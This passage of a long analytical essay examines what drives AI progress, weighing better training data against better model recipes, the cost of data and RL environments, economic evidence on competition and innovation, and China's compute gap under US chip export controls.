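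"Better" data, on this account, means data closer to what developers want the model to do, which in practice often means closer to the benchmarks. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If he is right about the cause, some of the measured progress may be narrower than it looks. He admits that his argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed evidence.

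Ho took up the question because his own estimates looked too large. His best guess of tenfold software progress a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 used its compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. His 80% range is 2 to 50 times a year, which over six years compounds to between 64-fold and about 16 billion-fold.

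Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with the few algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, though he is not convinced that the numbers support this. As evidence for data, he points out that models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. His 2024 study attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result.

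### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Millidge suggested settling the matter by training an old and a new type of model on both old and new data, with compute held fixed. In 2026, researchers ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, meaning a network design with its training algorithm and settings.

The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, and the dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe was OLMo 2, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, and the dataset was UltraFineWeb. Its makers started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a separate program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

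The team trained combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and amount of text. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the datasets contain different text and scores for predicting it aren't comparable. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same OLMES score as an older one.

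At the largest budget, the change from 2019 to 2025 data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and the change in recipe was worth 3.7 times. Six years separate the two, so the yearly rates are the sixth roots:

12.0^(1/6) ≈ 1.51 for data

3.7^(1/6) ≈ 1.24 for models

Each year, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by about a third, and better recipes cut it by about a fifth. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain.

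### Why the gains do not multiply

The researchers directly compared a 2025 recipe trained on 2025 data with the 2019 combination and found it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57 times a year. If the two separate gains multiplied, it would be about 44 times as efficient (12.0 × 3.7).

Multiplying the two gains is correct only if each improvement is worth the same with or without the other. Suppose both gains are measured from the 2019 combination. A developer that adopts the new data first gains a factor of 12 from the data, then a further factor of only 1.25 (15 ÷ 12) from the new recipe. If it adopts the recipe first, it gains a factor of 3.7 from the recipe, then about 4 from the data. Data contributes more in either order, and its share of the logarithmic gain averages 72% across the two orders.

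One possible reason the compute gains from better recipes and better data don't fully multiply is that the improvements partly fix the same weaknesses. Another is that test scores don't convert into compute at a constant rate. For example, a new recipe might add 5 points to a model's score on any dataset. If ten times the compute also adds 5 points on the old data, the recipe is worth a factor of 10 in compute there. If ten times the compute adds 8 points on the new data, the same 5 points are worth a factor of only 10^(5/8), or about 4.2. The recipe and data gains then add up exactly in points, but their combined gain in compute is less than the product of the separate gains.

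That would fit the team's finding that, across the full grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. That may be true for scores, but multiplying the headline figures to get a total overstates it threefold.

Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the shortfall by itself. The joint estimate has a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, or 11 to 20 times over six years. Even the low ends of the separate ranges multiply to about 26 times, which is above the joint range. But the researchers warn that the real uncertainty is larger, especially for the recipes, because they had limited means to tune each one's settings.

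### How far the result carries

The largest of these training runs used about one fifty-millionth as much compute as Grok 4's. This difference in scale affects the value of data in two opposite ways.

Careful filtering may help frontier models less than small ones. Small models gain a lot from it because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models have capacity to spare. If the developer of a large model filters too strictly, too little text remains and the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

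But the experiment also measures almost none of the benefit of having more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. OpenWebText would be far too small for a frontier model, which trains on trillions of tokens.

The results also depend on the choice of test. One of the datasets, the Pile, drew on 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, yet models trained on it scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests consist of general questions in ordinary English, so training on patents helps little. A test of legal or technical knowledge might have reversed the order, as one would expect from Millidge's account.

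The experiment also left out synthetic data, examples written by hired experts, and reinforcement learning, which the researchers themselves say produced many of the gains of the past two years. Their result is good evidence that, up to 2025, curating web text improved small models more than new recipes did, but it can't be used to estimate data's share of progress at the frontier in 2026.

Their total is also far below most other estimates. Progress of 1.57 times a year compounds to 15-fold over six years, while the threefold annual rate from Ho's 2024 study would compound to more than 700-fold. Some of the difference is presumably progress that appears only in larger models.

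A rougher calculation gives data a similar role. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering that suits the software to the chips, and 8 to better data. Only the total is measured; the breakdown is a guess by someone who says they have never trained a language model. Still, the essay estimates that learning algorithms have improved by about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the transformer and the better balance of text and parameters, which is close to the experiment's 24%.

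### What the model research was for

The researchers who ran the experiment warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, and that saving compute was secondary. As models grow, the adjustments to their weights can become unstable, memory runs out, and the connections between chips become too slow. Much of the research addressed these problems. For example, mixture-of-experts designs use only part of a large network for each token, and FlashAttention reorders the transformer's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data in and out of memory.

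An experiment with small models captures little of the engineering work that keeps chips running efficiently, and the same is true of most outside estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. An outsider would see more compute and no better algorithms, but without the engineers' work the company would have lost a third of its useful computation.

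The shares of progress from the experiment don't show how much progress would slow if one kind of work stopped. Developers could still have trained much larger models on worse text if data curation had stopped in 2019, but much of the later growth in compute might have been useless if model research had stopped then.

### The limits of human text

Most of the datasets in the experiment are selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A better filter finds more of the good pages in the archive but can't add any, so the gains from filtering must eventually run out.

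The supply of pages is also limited. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports an Epoch AI estimate that developers will nearly exhaust high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032. The date is so close because datasets are growing exponentially. If they grow 3.7-fold a year, a stock ten times as large as today's biggest dataset would last about 21 months. At 2.5-fold, the slower of the two published estimates, it would last two and a half years.

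People will keep writing, but they won't write 2.5 times as much every year. AI models also produce a growing share of new web text, and 姚 warns of "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the errors of the previous one and drifts further from reality.

Developers can generate synthetic data deliberately, with much more control. For a screening model at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, and a program from the data company Snorkel AI applied them. The team refined the rules against 3,200 real records hand-labelled by experts, and the finished model identified a subtype of cancer with 93% accuracy. With the rules and checks, a limited amount of the experts' time produced a much larger dataset.

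Nobody has shown publicly that synthetic data can replace fresh human text in pre-training frontier models. The researchers behind the 2019–2025 experiment say that if it can't, the main source of progress in pre-training will stall, although they have no particular reason to expect this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether a lack of data would hold back AI systems that speed up their own development. One objection is that these systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought concludes that such limits would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

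### Buying practice

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. The developer has to supply an environment, which consists of tasks, a place for the model to carry them out, and a way to check the result. An environment might include a working copy of a shopping website, instructions to return an order, and a program that checks whether the return went through. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, explains that developers hire other companies to build many of these copies because the engineering is slow and repetitive.

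Estimates of what developers spend on RL environments vary widely. Barber and Denain, in an essay for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC, an investment firm, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, though it expected AI developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures could be accurate for their time, since the higher one is a plan and the lower one is an outsider's estimate for coding and computer-use environments.

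Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an economic reason to spend more. In training like DeepSeek's, the model attempts each task 64 times. If an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, one training run costs

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 per task

If the developer reuses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 of compute on it. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would make little sense if a bad task wasted that compute. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The compute figure also depends heavily on the token price, and at $1.50 per million tokens it would be only $240. Still, compute and data of this kind are complements, so a shortage of either reduces the value of the other.

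Total spending on data is only slightly easier to estimate. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* gives a rough figure, from investors and people in the industry, of more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it spent by about five companies. If OpenAI accounted for a fifth of that, it spent about $2 billion on data. It spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), so data would have taken about a tenth of its research budget. That share doesn't measure how important data was to progress.

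The market has grown quickly since. Mercor, a marketplace that matches engineers, lawyers and doctors with AI developers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. At the first-half rate, revenue for 2026 would be about 3.4 times that of 2025, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of frontier training runs. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence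 for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Mercor's growth doesn't measure the growth of the whole market, because Mercor probably gained some customers from Scale AI. Scale had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, when developers across the industry bought from it and it was not yet closely tied to Meta.

### Whether pressure produces better data

AI companies trained the early chatbots on web pages that people had written to communicate with one another. Competition could make the companies collect and filter forum posts from 2008 sooner, but it could not increase the number of those posts.

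When data has to be made for the purpose, a company in a hurry can get more of it by paying more. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data companies, describes an entrepreneur with a profitable AI application who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend told him to give up the product and sell his data. According to the report, a record of how a user worked through a task can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of an office task for about 10,000 yuan. Chinese developers also buy data abroad. Forbes estimates that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

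As human text runs short and developers rely more on data they buy or make, it becomes harder to separate the effect of data on progress from the effect of commercial pressure. Most buyers are companies that compete directly with one another, which at least suggests that rivalry drives the purchases.

Spending figures for expert-written tasks can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of a new method that made the tasks worth buying. The tasks became much more valuable once developers had learned to train reasoning models, and a company with no rivals would also have wanted them.

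The 2019–2025 experiment offers a more direct reason for caution, because every dataset in it was public. The whole 12-fold gain therefore came from work that its makers gave away. Some of them may have wanted to keep up with the leading companies, but they weren't selling access to a better model. For this kind of data, scientific curiosity and a tradition of openness seem to have been enough for fast progress.

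Money and haste don't guarantee good data either. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers have begun to test whether each purchase improves a model, and have blacklisted suppliers of bad data. Some vendors reportedly sell test questions to developers that want higher benchmark scores, which makes models look better without improving them. Even carefully made tests can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Similar faults in a training task would reward a model for the wrong behaviour.

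MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* reports the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that environments improved over the past two years mostly because developers learned what to build, rather than because of spending. If he is right, a rival with the same budget couldn't have bought the improvement straight away, because it would first have had to learn what to order.

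## Whether more competitors make innovation faster

The commercial view assumes that developers with more rivals work harder, and that AI therefore advances faster. Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds up innovation in general. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, trace the dispute to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1942 that concentrated industries innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that they innovate less. A 1989 review found the evidence inconclusive. Later studies of single industries have been more informative, mainly because they show the conditions under which competition speeds up or slows innovation.

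### Arrow and Schumpeter

Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an innovation than a newcomer does, because sales of the new product mostly replace the monopolist's existing sales. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from a product, and an improved version would raise that to $150 million. The improvement is worth only $50 million a year to the monopolist, while a newcomer with no sales to lose could earn $90 million from it. If it costs the equivalent of $70 million a year to develop, only the newcomer will pay for it. Arrow's argument fits Google's hesitation before ChatGPT, when Google had search advertising to protect.

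If rivals can copy the newcomer within months, and the price war leaves it with $20 million a year, the newcomer won't pay for the improvement even if it costs only $40 million. The monopolist, which nobody can undercut, still will. This illustrates Schumpeter's argument that companies innovate when they expect to keep the profits, and that market power lets them keep more. *Competition and Innovation*, a 2011 paper, states a testable version of this argument, that stronger patent monopolies bring faster productivity growth, and notes that few studies had tested it.

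The two arguments are compatible because Arrow assumes that a newcomer keeps the gains from its innovation, while Schumpeter assumes that it loses them to rivals who copy it. Whether more competitors make innovation faster therefore depends on how quickly rivals can copy.

### Patent races

Around 1980, several economists modelled innovation as a race for a patent. In the simplest kind, which Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe as memoryless, each firm's breakthrough arrives at random, at a rate that depends on what the firm spends now and not on what it has already spent. If N firms each make breakthroughs at a rate of x a year, then

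expected wait for the first breakthrough = 1 / (N × x)

One firm with a rate of 0.5 innovations per year takes two years on average to innovate. Adding a second identical firm cuts the average wait for the first innovation to one year. If the fear of losing leads both firms to raise their rate to 0.75, the wait falls to eight months.

Whether rivalry makes each firm try harder depends on how firms pay for their research. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms commit their whole budget at the start, and an extra rival makes each of them spend less, although total spending still rises. In a 1980 model by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, firms pay for as long as the race lasts, and an extra rival makes each of them spend more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger doesn't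 grow with their number.

The time saved in the example comes mostly from having two attempts instead of one, and a rich monopolist could pay for two teams itself. The benefit also shrinks quickly as more firms join. At a rate of 0.5 per year for each firm, going from one firm to two saves a year, while going from five to six saves less than a month.

### The inverted U

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported that British industries produced the most patents at moderate levels of competition, and fewer where competition was very weak or very strong. They measured competition by the Lerner index, the difference between a product's price and its cost as a share of the price. Goettler and Gordon describe this evidence as suggestive. Aghion and colleagues also offered an explanation, which a much simplified two-firm example can illustrate.

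When one firm is a step ahead, it earns $100 million a year and the other earns nothing. When they are level, their profits depend on how hard they compete on price. Suppose each extra $100 million a year that a firm could earn by innovating leads it to make one improvement a year on average. A firm that is behind also gets 0.7 improvements a year by copying, and a firm that is ahead makes no improvements until its rival catches up.

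With no price competition, level firms earn $50 million each, and pulling ahead is worth another $50 million. Each firm then makes 0.5 improvements a year, so one of them pulls ahead after 12 months on average. The other firm can gain $50 million by catching up. With that incentive and the ability to copy, its rate is 1.2 a year, so it catches up after 10 months on average.

| Price competition when level | Profit of each level firm | Months until one pulls ahead | Months until the other catches up | Months between advances of the frontier |
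|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 12.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| Moderate | $25 million | 8.0 | 12.6 | 20.6 |
| Fierce | $0 | 6.0 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Fiercer competition gives level firms more reason to innovate, since getting ahead lets them escape it. But it also gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, since catching up would start a price war, so the industry spends longer with a leader that is not innovating. Moderate competition gives the fastest progress here, though only by a month or two. Without the copying, fierce competition would eventually stop progress, because the second firm would never catch up.

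In the table, the intensity of competition varies while the number of firms stays at two. Adding competitors and intensifying competition can have opposite effects on innovation. Goettler and Gordon cite work by Xavier Vives in which firms innovate less when they have more competitors, but more when customers can more easily substitute one firm's product for another's.

### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon asked what would have happened to computer processors if Intel had never competed with AMD. The two companies sold 95% of the processors in personal computers, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. The researchers collected prices, market shares, production costs and speed tests for each quarter from 1993 to 2004. They then built a model in which both firms set prices and research spending every quarter, and consumers decide whether to buy now or wait for something better.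 They set the strength of consumers' preferences and the productivity of each firm's research so that the model reproduced the averages in the data, and then removed AMD from the model.

The researchers estimated that with Intel alone, innovation would have been 4.2% faster, but prices would have been 50% higher and consumers worse off by $12 billion a year. When they instead replaced AMD with a second Intel, innovation was about 16% slower than in the real industry, because the two equal firms competed so hard on price that they earned less from research.

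The reason is that processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so without AMD, Intel would have competed mainly with the chips it had already sold. To sell customers new ones, it would have had to make them noticeably better, and as a monopolist it could have charged a lot for the improvement.

To get that 4.2%, though, Intel as a monopolist would have spent about $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as the two firms together in the model. These figures are estimates, since AMD never left the market. In the model, competition led to faster innovation if enough first-time buyers kept arriving, if buyers cared more about quality and less about price, or if a firm that was behind could learn a moderate amount from the leader. If it could learn nothing, it eventually gave up, and if it could learn a great deal, leading was hardly worth the expense.

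### Quicker and poorer work in structural biology

The Intel study measures the speed of innovation by the quality of the product. In science, a team can also finish sooner by doing worse work. Hill and Stein looked for this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can separate the quality of the work from the importance of the topic.

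They first estimated each protein's scientific potential from what researchers knew before starting work on it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished the structures of these proteins more than two months sooner, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

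Structures of important proteins might be of poorer quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tried to control for difficulty, which made little difference. They also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded groups tasked with mapping as many kinds of protein as possible. Those groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for everyone else, so they have much less reason to race. The link between a protein's potential and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as one would expect if racing caused it. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they had rivals said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

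Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Part of the time saved by racing was therefore offset by the time later researchers spent repeating the experiments. A small prize was enough to produce this behaviour. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that a team that lost a race received only 21% fewer citations.

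### Opening Bell's patents

In the 1950s the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers and invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its existing patents for free and to stay out of other industries. The government had wanted to break Bell up, but the Defense Department lobbied against it, so the structure of the telephone industry did not change. The settlement therefore isolates unusually well the effect of giving other firms access to a dominant company's technology.

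Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited the 7,820 Bell patents, compared with similar patents from elsewhere. Over the next five years, citations rose by 17% overall, by 32% from start-ups and individual inventors, and by only about 6% from large, old companies. Bell built less on its own patents, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

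The whole increase came from outside the telephone industry. Within the industry, Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Bell's factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a newcomer could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues' published version (2020) confirms that the rise in innovation lasted and occurred only in other markets.

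Schumpeter's defenders can also cite this case, since a monopoly produced the inventions. But Bell was a regulated monopoly with a protected rate of return, so it could pay for basic research with no obvious commercial use, and it lost little by giving up royalties in industries where it didn't compete. An order that opened up a company's technology in its main market might well discourage it from inventing more. The settlement is therefore good evidence that access to existing inventions speeds up other firms' work, but weaker evidence about what makes a leading firm invent.

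### Three models of AI developers

Economists have recently built models of AI companies in particular, and their results differ because they start from different assumptions.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. For example, a single firm with 100 units might put 60 into speed, while five firms with 20 units each might put in 16 each, or 80 in total. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that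 a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption of a fixed pool of resources, because all the extra speed has to come out of safety. If AI developers already spent 95% of their resources on speed, adding competitors could raise that spending by at most about 5%. Dividing the chips among more developers might also slow progress more than competition speeds it up. Under the relationship between compute and test scores that Mertens and colleagues measured, a developer with a quarter of the chips would score 38% on a test where a developer with all of them would score 50%. But if a new competitor brings in new investors, the pool grows and the model understates the effect of entry.

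In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competitive pressure can either speed up or delay the release of AI systems. The paper models two companies, each with a finished AI system that may be dangerous. Each can release its system now, or test it first and release it later if it passes. A company that releases a dangerous system pays for the damage and withdraws it. A company that releases a safe system before its rival keeps more than half the market afterwards.

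Their formulas are easiest to follow with numbers. Let a safe system earn 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, let a dangerous one cost 500, and suppose there is a 20% chance that both systems are dangerous. Releasing immediately then has an expected result of 80 − 100 = −20. If tests catch every danger, the two companies together do best by waiting. But releasing first brings an expected later gain of

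80 × (first mover's market share − 0.5)

If the first mover's share is 80%, the gain from releasing early is 24, which outweighs the expected loss, so both companies release early. At 70% the gain is 16, and each company releases early only if it expects the other to, because the two would then split the loss. At 60% the gain is 8, and both wait.

When tests are less reliable, the companies may wait too long to release their systems. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%, the first mover's share is 60%, and tests catch 70% of dangerous systems. Each company would expect to earn 12.5 if both released now, but only 5.6 if both waited. If only one released, it would expect to lose 5, while its rival could watch what happened and would expect to earn 30. So neither goes first, although both would be better off if they released together.

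In this model, firms rush to release because moving first gives them an advantage, and they delay because they can learn from a rival's release. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI, including the data early users provide and the trouble of switching from an assistant that has learned a user's habits. But where switching is easy, leaders don't keep their customers for long, as the rapid loss of market share on OpenRouter shows. The systems in the model already exist, so competition affects when firms release them, not how capable they are.

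*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) mainly studies AI's use of electricity, but in one extension two developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition reduces what a developer earns from extra capability, because it shares the market and because its revenue grows more slowly when its rival improves too. Developers therefore give more weight to energy costs and may stop short of the frontier. This is close to Schumpeter's argument, and it depends on the market being small enough for the lost revenue to matter. In one calibrated example, both developers still push for the frontier once the market is worth more than about $170 billion. Gui and Dai consider a market of that size plausible, given that American AI investment reached $286 billion in 2025.

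### Races among open-weight developers

Many developers take an open-weight model, train it a little further and publish the result. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) tests whether Hill and Stein's account of scientific races applies to them. It uses data on 66,935 modified models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. These were based on 805 originals from 2024, and each came out within a year of its original. The paper compares how many "likes" the modified models received, after adjusting for downloads of both the modified model and its original.

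Models released 100 days later had about 10% fewer likes, and models released in a week with twice as many competing releases had about 4% fewer. The first pattern held in 11 of the 12 months in which the originals came out, and the second held in 10.

So developers who want recognition do seem to have a reason to hurry. But Liu and colleagues had only the total likes as of February 2026, and earlier models had had longer to collect them, which could explain some of the difference. They also acknowledge that likes don't measure quality. Hill and Stein found that hurried work was worse, but the Hugging Face data don't show whether hurried models are worse too. Modifying a published model also costs far less than training one at the frontier, where finishing a month sooner may require a new data centre.

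### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Intel would have innovated without AMD because it had to persuade customers to replace the chips they already owned, but this mostly doesn't apply to AI companies. Their customers usually pay by subscription or by the token, so a monopolist would keep earning money from an old model. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because people who have downloaded one can keep using it for free, and a company that wanted to charge them would have to offer something better. Otherwise, an AI monopolist would lack what Zhang and colleagues identify as one of the main rewards for a better model, the profit it takes from rivals.

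Two other features of the industry suggest that competition speeds up innovation. First, many customers, especially programmers, will switch quickly to a better AI model. Goettler and Gordon's economic model predicts faster innovation with two firms than with one when buyers care enough about quality, though buyers who want the cheapest adequate product have the opposite effect. Second, the leading developers appear to be close in performance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the performance frontier has become more crowded over time, although developers keep their different strengths. If Aghion and colleagues are right, firms this close together have the most to gain from pulling ahead.

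The effect of copying is harder to assess, because copying helps lagging developers keep competing but also gives the leader less time to profit from an invention. Frontier developers have still kept increasing their spending, so copying has evidently not yet removed the reward for being first. It might if imitation became much faster or investors became less patient.

None of these studies shows that a sixth frontier developer would change the pace much. The patent-race formula suggests that most of the gain comes from the first few competitors, and in AI a newcomer would also bid for the same limited supply of chips. The Bell settlement suggests that whether newcomers can get what they need to compete matters more than how many there are. Telephone makers had the patents but no access to customers. AI start-ups can reach customers easily and read much of the research, but many cannot get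 enough compute to use it at the frontier.

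## China's progress under chip export controls

China since 2022 is the closest case to a natural experiment on whether pressure or inputs drive AI progress. Chinese developers compete fiercely with one another, and their government wants them to lead the world, but they have had too few chips since the United States began to block sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If pressure sets the pace of progress, China should have stayed close to the frontier despite the shortage, whereas if inputs set it, China should have fallen behind by an amount that depends on the size of the shortage.

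### Four years of changing rules

The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of AI chips from 2022, then tightened the rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The 2022 rules set performance limits, so Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 that met them. The United States banned the H800 in 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the much weaker H20. From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It sold none there in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

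The Trump administration then loosened the rules, and by 8 December 2025 it had approved sales of the H200, according to MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The Institute for Progress, another think tank, calculates that this chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20. But Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Chinese officials had not yet approved any H200 imports and were telling laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

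Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped sales of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce the caps, but did not formally withdraw them until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The replacement rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to get their own licence.

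### The gap in compute

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data centre's capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment outside the buildings, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips the buildings contained.

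They estimate that Horinger can do as much calculation as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed 1.475 million H100-equivalents there, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Horinger has grown from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for early 2028, which is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

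The gap is larger in chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Export controls keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't fit as many transistors on a chip. Fast memory is even scarcer. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's, though it expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

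A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions. But in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

China also has Nvidia chips and chips from other domestic makers, so the national gap is smaller than the gap between the two companies. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's.

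### The gap in months

Wang estimates that the leading American developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to a House committee in April 2026, put the lag at "several months or more".

The gap looks smaller in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% for October. Scores on a test with a maximum mark tend to converge, so the estimates in months are more informative. The frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a gap of six to nine months equals 7 to 10.5 points.

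It may seem surprising that a country with a seventh of the compute is less than a year behind. It is less surprising when the two gaps are in the same units. If both countries have equally good software and their compute grows at the same rate, then

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute grows 15-fold a year if software improves threefold, and 50-fold if it improves tenfold.

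| Measure of the compute gap | Size | Lag if software improves 3× a year | Lag if software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capacity (Wang) | 7-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | 14-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | 25-fold | 14 months | 10 months |

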